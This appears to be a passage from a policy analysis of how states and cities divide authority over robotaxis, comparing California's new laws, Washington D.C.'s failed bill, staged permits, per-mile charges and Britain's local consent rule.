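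A city can learn this way only if other cities go first, and every city has a reason to wait. A city without robotaxis can still serve as a comparison in studies of traffic or injuries, for example, but only if someone collects the same data there as in cities that have them. Waymo already operates in 15 markets, so other cities would probably learn less from one more refusal now than they would have in 2018.

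Smith makes a different case for letting places choose, comparing local rules and restrictions to a steam valve that releases pressure before a boiler explodes. He was writing about Congress overriding states and cities, so his argument supports state authority as much as a local veto. The argument is plausible, but surveys haven't tested whether people become less hostile to a technology when they can refuse it.

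Local resistance can also increase pressure for state preemption. Minnesota state senator Scott Dibble called a ban on local control a "non-starter". But pledges by Minneapolis council members to ban driverless cars could speed up statewide legislation, according to Axios' *Debate over driverless cars heats up at Minnesota's Capitol* (2026). The state had already taken away the city's power to set ride-hailing pay in 2024.

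### Which level of government suits which question?

In a 2023 letter to Congress, associations of states, cities and counties used a stop sign to explain how governments could divide responsibility. The federal government can require a vehicle to recognize and obey the sign, while states and cities make and enforce the law requiring drivers to stop (National Conference of State Legislatures (2023)). Governments could divide responsibility for robotaxis in roughly the same way.

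| Question | Level best suited | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can the software drive safely? | Federal, with states filling the gap until standards exist | The same software runs in many cities, and few cities can test it |
| Should a dangerous fleet stop or shrink? | State, acting on reports from cities | One order can cover a whole region |
| Where may cars stop, and which streets are closed? | City | Conditions differ by block and change daily |
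| May a service cross city lines? | State or a regional body | One city's refusal affects its neighbors |
| Who pays for road use and curb space? | City, with the state's permission | The city bears many of the costs |
| Who helps drivers who lose work? | State, with a local say on how fast fleets grow | Drivers live and work across city lines |

The California legislature has already authorized San Francisco to tax robotaxi, Uber and Lyft rides and spend the money on transportation. Smith and Wansley prefer charges on every kind of vehicle. A tax on robotaxis alone could push people back into their own cars, which also cause congestion and may crash more often than robotaxis.

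People who accept the general division of authority between states and cities can still disagree about licensing. The Reason Foundation's *Minnesota House File 3513 strikes an appropriate balance on autonomous vehicle regulation* says a statewide policy against treating AVs differently leaves cities free to manage roads and traffic. The League of Minnesota Cities objected to the bill because cities would lose permits and fees. If managing traffic includes deciding how many robotaxis to allow downtown, the bill would have taken some of that authority away from cities.

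### Where the division breaks down

The school-bus violations in Austin belong in more than one row of the table. The fault was in software that Waymo used in many cities, so the federal government was the right body to demand a recall. But the evidence came from cameras on local buses, and the danger was greatest at certain stops and times of day. While federal regulators investigated, nobody in Austin could keep the cars away from those stops. A veto would have protected children only in the city that used it, while cars with the same software kept driving past buses elsewhere.

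Cities' motives also overlap. Minneapolis's proposed monitor would have been both a safety measure and a job. If the law let cities regulate jobs but not driving, the council would defend the monitor as a jobs rule, and a company would argue that it was really a safety rule. A veto has the same problem, because a council could turn down a company to protect taxi drivers and say it was worried about traffic. Smith expects years of litigation over what states could still do if Congress wrote such boundaries into federal law.

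The gap is worst when a city has evidence of danger and the responsible agency doesn't have to respond to it. In a state like Texas, where suspension is slow and cities can't restrict the cars themselves, a veto that the city council could use after service begins would offer real protection. But the council could also use it against a safe service, for almost any reason. California has less need to take that risk because its DMV can act within days, but San Francisco's long wait for action on stalls shows that even a capable state agency may not respond to a city's warning.

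## How can a city have a say without a veto?

California's cities cannot refuse robotaxis, but their police can now write up the cars' traffic violations, and their emergency officials can order the cars out of an area. Washington's failed bill would have added other tools, including a limit on fleet size and a charge per mile. A government could turn some of these tools into a hidden ban by setting terms that no company could meet, much as the Minneapolis council's human-monitor rule would have done. In a state with strong preemption, the legislature or a state agency would have to adopt most of these tools.

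### Letting a fleet grow in stages

Under a staged permit, a company starts with a small fleet or area and can expand only after it meets set targets. San Francisco asked for something like this in 2023, and California adopted part of the idea in its April 2026 rules. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a robotaxi company must test for 50,000 miles with a human monitor and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to carry the public.

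A large company could easily meet the 50,000-mile requirement, because 200 cars each driving 150 miles a day would cover that distance in less than two days. The rule also requires only mileage, so a company could meet it even if its cars repeatedly blocked buses.

After a service opens, the DMV can now cut the number of cars in an area, shorten their hours, keep them off certain roads or require a person on board. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in 2023 it had to ask Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it fixed the problem. Cities can send evidence, but they can't impose these restrictions themselves.

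A permit could instead tie fleet growth to results. Suppose a company starts with 50 cars and may double its fleet after any quarter in which it meets both targets below. The targets and results are invented.

| Measure | Target | First-quarter result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls of more than two minutes in a traffic lane | At most 1 per 10,000 miles | 55 in 682,500 miles, or 0.8 per 10,000 | Yes |
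| Clearing a blocked street after an emergency official calls | Within 10 minutes for at least 90% of calls | 17 of 20 calls, or 85% | No |

The fleet would stay at 50 cars for another quarter. But with only 20 calls, a company could pass by luck. A company that typically clears only 80 percent of streets in time would have about a 21 percent chance of meeting the second target. If the permit counted a full year of 80 calls, that chance would fall to about 1 percent, though a good company would have to wait a year to add cars.

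Quarterly rates are also a poor guide to rare failures. During San Francisco's December 2025 power outage, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. A company could meet the stall target every quarter until a similar event. The permit would need a separate test, such as a drill in which many cars request help from remote staff at once.

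The definition of a stall matters just as much. California's new reporting rules count an "immobilization" only when somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it away, in person or remotely. Crews are known to have retrieved cars 63 times during the outage. If no other stops qualified, a report using that definition would have left out about 96 percent of the stops.

A staged permit becomes a hidden ban if the targets are impossible to meet, or if officials can change them whenever a company gets close. Publishing the targets before anyone applies and letting companies appeal to the state would both reduce that risk.

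Published requirements might also help with public trust. The committee cites a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety in which 81 percent of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61 percent said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The advocacy group campaigns for such requirements, and respondents may not react as they predicted, but the poll suggests that many of them object more to the lack of rules than to the cars.

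### Traffic notices without fines

AB 1777, a California law passed in 2024, lets police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. Officers could start doing so on July 1, 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marks the driving as a clear danger to others. The DMV can then ask for video and for records of the car's speed, braking and steering.

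The law sets no fine for a notice. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in AV safety, told ABC7 News (*Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*) that a fine of a few hundred dollars would matter little to a large business. He saw some merit in the argument that counting notices could be enough if it led the company to change something.

However, the score may be inaccurate because the DMV relies on companies to report their own violations. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and the California Assembly Transportation Committee found no clear way for officers to check that the company forwarded the original. A police department could keep copies and compare its count with the DMV's.

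Cities can hardly use notices as a hidden ban, because no number of them automatically stops a service. For the same reason, notices may not protect anyone. A human driver with enough violations loses their license, but it is unclear what the DMV will do about a company with hundreds.

### Ordering cars out of an emergency

AB 1777 also lets dispatchers, police officers and other first responders order a company to keep its cars out of an area for a specified time. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. California's DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars violate an order. Austin's dispatch system also warns companies about emergencies, but the city can only expect them to cooperate.

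The two-minute limit covers only the company's instruction to its cars. The cars can take longer to leave, and one that has stalled or lost its connection may not move at all. Local officials also have to give notice in advance that they want to use the process, because the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) gives a company 30 business days from that notice to set it up. A fire department that first asks on the day of a disaster may have no way to send an order.

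The law defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" that requires immediate action. A city therefore can't use these orders to keep robotaxis out of a planned street fair, let alone to keep them out of downtown permanently.

### What SB 1246 requires

State senator Dave Cortese tried to win permit powers for cities in 2024, failed, and returned with a narrower bill in 2026. SB 1246 passed the Assembly 65–11, the Senate agreed to the final text 28–7, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 30. It takes effect on July 1, 2028, two and a half years after the San Francisco outage.

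The League of California Cities supported the bill because companies did not have to send anyone when their cars crashed or blocked a street, which could leave local crews to deal with them. Conklin (2026), a lobbyist for the league, gave this reason in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*. Under the new law, a company must immediately send a technician when an emergency official asks for one. Parking and traffic officers can also ask. If a software or network failure disables much of a fleet, the company must tell local dispatchers where the affected cars are.

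The law also addresses the problem in the San Francisco outage, when Waymo's cars waited for overloaded remote staff. Companies will need enough staff to answer all requests immediately, and enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous requests they expect. Each company estimates that number itself, so capacity could still fall short if the estimate is too low.

Earlier drafts were stricter. According to a California Legislature analysis of amendments, the bill once required a technician to arrive within 10 minutes. Lawmakers loosened this to 20 minutes for at least 90 percent of incidents, and cut the required remote staff from one for every three cars to one for every five. The Reason Foundation had objected to the original bill's "rigid, prescriptive rules" in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026). The final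 law drops both the staffing ratio and the fixed arrival time, and requires the DMV to write guidelines on reasonable arrival times that account for factors such as traffic, location and fleet size.

The most important change for cities is that they can sue. A court can impose up to $5,000 for each failure to send a technician or to notify the city of a fleetwide problem. It can impose up to $10,000 for each car that interferes with emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician, so a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine for 20 minutes would not trigger the larger penalty. The law sets no separate penalty for failing to meet the DMV's arrival guidelines.

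If the law had applied during the outage, and all 63 retrieved cars had met the conditions for the larger penalty, San Francisco could have won at most $630,000. That is a small sum for a company worth $126 billion, though a public trial might concern it more. The city and the company could also disagree about when the 30 minutes began for the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold. State rules now require companies to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds, which should make such disputes rarer.

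SB 1246 gives cities a remedy after something has gone wrong, but no power to limit a fleet. A city would find it hard to turn that remedy into a ban, because a judge decides the penalties and must consider how serious the violation was and whether it was repeated.

### What changed in Washington's bill

A D.C. Council bill contained the widest set of local tools any US city had considered, but Bash reported it dead on November 12, 2026, after disputes over jobs and safety. The tools had changed considerably between May, when the Council received the bill, and the November version that Rogers analyzed.

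| Provision | May version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet limit | 200 cars per company, which the transportation department could raise | 200 per company and 800 citywide, which only a new law could raise |
| Charge per mile | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Upfront fees for 200 cars | $6 million | $165,000 |
| Testing in the District before applying | 180 days and 250,000 miles | 90 days and 75,000 driverless miles |
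| Wheelchair-accessible cars | No required number | First cars by 2032 at the latest, 20% of the fleet by 2034 |
| Right to organize | None | Ride-hailing drivers and contractors who maintain the cars or chargers |
| If the department missed its deadline | It had to explain the delay in writing | The company got its approval automatically |

The cap of 200 cars per company would have allowed a fleet in Washington nearly as dense as Waymo's in the Bay Area. Washington has about 61 square miles of land, so a full fleet would have come to 3.3 cars per square mile, compared with about 3.6 in Waymo's Bay Area service area, according to the September 2026 estimates. But four companies could have used up the citywide limit, leaving no room for a fifth, even one with a better safety record. The November cap also gave companies no way to earn a larger fleet, as a staged permit would have.

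### What the charge would add to a ride

The per-mile charge was meant to discourage companies from letting empty cars circle, according to Axios. It applied to every mile, so a company passing on the full charge would have to bill riders for the empty miles too. A trip of d miles would then cost an extra r × d ÷ p, where r is the charge per mile and p is the share of the fleet's miles with a passenger on board.

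From 2023 through the third quarter of 2025, Waymo's California cars carried passengers for 32.3 million of their 61.5 million miles, so p is about 0.525. The next table applies that figure to an assumed four-mile trip in a car that averages 150 miles a day. It spreads the upfront fees over three years, the permit length in the May version.

| Added to a four-mile trip | May version | November version |
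|---|---|---|
| Charge per mile | $1.14 | $0.57 |
| Upfront fees, fleet of 200 | $1.39 | $0.04 |
| Upfront fees, fleet of 50 | $5.57 | $0.05 |

Under the May version, even a full-sized fleet would have paid more in fees than in mileage charges. The fees would have been a far greater burden on a small company, which supports Uber's worry about a Waymo monopoly. *Aligning Autonomous Vehicles with Sustainability Goals*, a Great Plains Institute guide for local governments, cites some estimates that opening a robotaxi service in a new city costs $15 million to $30 million. The fees would have added 20 to 40 percent to that cost.

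In *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Sidley warned that the costs and restrictions in the May version of the D.C. bill could complicate a launch. Witnesses at the July hearing also disputed its ban on paid rides before 2028, according to Holland & Knight (2026). By November, the bill's costs could no longer plausibly keep robotaxis out.

The charge is a weak way to reduce empty driving. At 15 cents a mile, a company that raised the share of its miles driven with passengers from 52.5 to 60 percent would save only 14 cents on a four-mile trip. The charge was the same at 3 a.m. as at rush hour, so it did little to move cars away from the most crowded streets. According to the Eno Center for Transportation, companies still objected that it would hold back the industry, while other witnesses pointed out that it would replace some of the gas tax that electric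 cars don't pay.

The charge also couldn't have done much for drivers. At 7.5 cents, it would have raised about $3.3 million a year from 800 cars. The November version set aside a quarter of the revenue, after administrative costs, for retraining in the first three years. Even before those costs, that is about $23 a year for each of the District's 35,000 gig workers. Not all of them would need retraining, but the fund was far too small to replace lost income.

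### Accessibility and the right to organize

Under the November bill, companies had to start adding wheelchair-accessible robotaxis by 2032, or 18 months after the District certified that one was in commercial service somewhere in the United States, whichever came first. Until 2032, this kept the city from demanding a vehicle that didn't exist. But if nobody had built a suitable one by then, the rule could have forced companies out. A city could avoid that by letting companies provide accessible vans with human drivers in the meantime, and judging them by waiting times.

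Organizing rights would not have limited robotaxis. Uber and Lyft drivers have little leverage over a company like Waymo, which doesn't need them, and their leverage over Uber would shrink as Uber offered more driverless rides. The contractors who maintain robotaxis would have had more leverage, since a fleet can't run without them.

### Data that cities can use

The NACTO guide recommends that cities collect companies' data through the Mobility Data Specification, a free shared format that covers vehicles' status, location and routes. A related format covers curb use. Cities can also use both formats to send information to companies, so every company can get notice of a closed street in the same form. This could spare companies from building a separate system for each city.

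The formats leave out personal information such as names, but companies can still reasonably object on privacy grounds. A record of a ride from a particular house to a clinic can identify someone without a name, especially if few people live at the address. Cities rarely need that much detail. For planning, they could collect trip data grouped by neighborhood and hour, and ask for exact times and places only when a car has crashed or blocked a street.

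Companies also have commercial reasons to keep data private. In 2022, Waymo sued the California DMV to stop it from releasing parts of Waymo's permit application that the company considered trade secrets. A competitor could use detailed trip records to see where demand is highest. The case for secrecy is much weaker for the number of stalls or the time it takes to remove a broken-down car, because that data would help a competitor very little.

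Washington's May bill made a similar distinction. It would have required companies to report every quarter how far their cars drove with passengers, on the way to pickups and for other reasons, as well as each time a car needed physical removal and how long that took. The city would have published the reports within five business days, leaving out confidential information. Companies would also have had to share a log of the potholes their cars detected.

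California's new immobilization reports will also be useful, because they include how long each car was stopped and whether it was on rail tracks or blocking an emergency crew. SB 1246 will add records of how quickly technicians respond. But it requires the DMV to publish only summaries for each company, so San Diego might see Waymo's statewide figures but not its local ones. A rule requiring a breakdown by city would fix this with little extra work.

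### Conditions in a contract

A city can also set conditions as a customer or a landlord. San Francisco's airport, for example, required Waymo to submit reports during its pilot and limited where it could pick up and drop off riders, according to the Great Plains Institute. Detroit has an agreement with another AV company, May Mobility, to provide free shuttles for older adults and disabled residents. Even where a state bars local regulation, a city may be able to choose what it buys, though state law could limit that too.

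Contracts work best for services that companies wouldn't otherwise offer. They give a city little protection against cars it hasn't hired, because a company that dislikes the terms can turn down the contract and keep operating on public streets.

### Britain's consent rule

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives local authorities more power than any of these tools. The national government decides whether a vehicle can safely drive itself, and a company needs a separate permit to carry passengers. If the service resembles a taxi or private hire service, the company also needs the consent of the local authority that licenses those vehicles, which in London is Transport for London.

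This arrangement gives local authorities a veto over the passenger service but leaves the judgment about driving software to the national government, so they do not each have to assess the technology. A local authority could still use its veto to protect its taxi drivers, who already have a relationship with the office making the decision.

Washington's bill would have given officials less discretion, allowing them to refuse a company on only three grounds. A US state that wanted to copy the British rule could add a similar list, set a deadline and require written reasons. A court could then check whether a city's reason was on the list.

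### Which tools protect the most?

The table starts with the tools least likely to turn into a hidden ban. The order is a judgment based on how each rule works, because most of the rules are too new to judge by their results or never took effect.

| Tool | What it mainly protects | How it could become a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency-area orders | Fire, police and ambulance access | Hardly at all, since each order is temporary |
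| Notices of noncompliance | Compliance with traffic law | Only if the state starts suspending companies over minor violations |
| Data sharing | The city's ability to find problems | Through demands too detailed to meet safely |
| City lawsuits under SB 1246 | Clear streets and quick help on the scene | Only through very frequent penalties |
| Charges per mile | Transit funding and, to a small extent, road space | Through a very high rate |
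| Accessibility deadlines | Wheelchair users | Through a deadline before suitable cars exist |
| Staged permits | Streets and emergency crews as a fleet grows | Through impossible or shifting targets |
| Fixed fleet caps | Road space and drivers' income | Through a low cap that officials can't raise |
| Local consent | Almost anything the city cares about | By refusing, unless the law limits the grounds |

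Contracts aren't in the table because a company can refuse one without losing access to the streets. Large upfront fees would rank near the bottom because they protect little besides the city's budget and shut out small companies first.

Emergency orders and data sharing are the easiest to justify because they put little burden on a careful company, but they would not have prevented San Francisco's blackout stalls. A staged permit might have, if it had included a realistic test of remote staff. Staged permits are riskier than emergency orders and data sharing, but much of that risk depends on who controls the targets. A state agency could set them for every city and let each city supply the evidence on whether a company had met them, so that a council opposed to robotaxis couldn't keep changing them.
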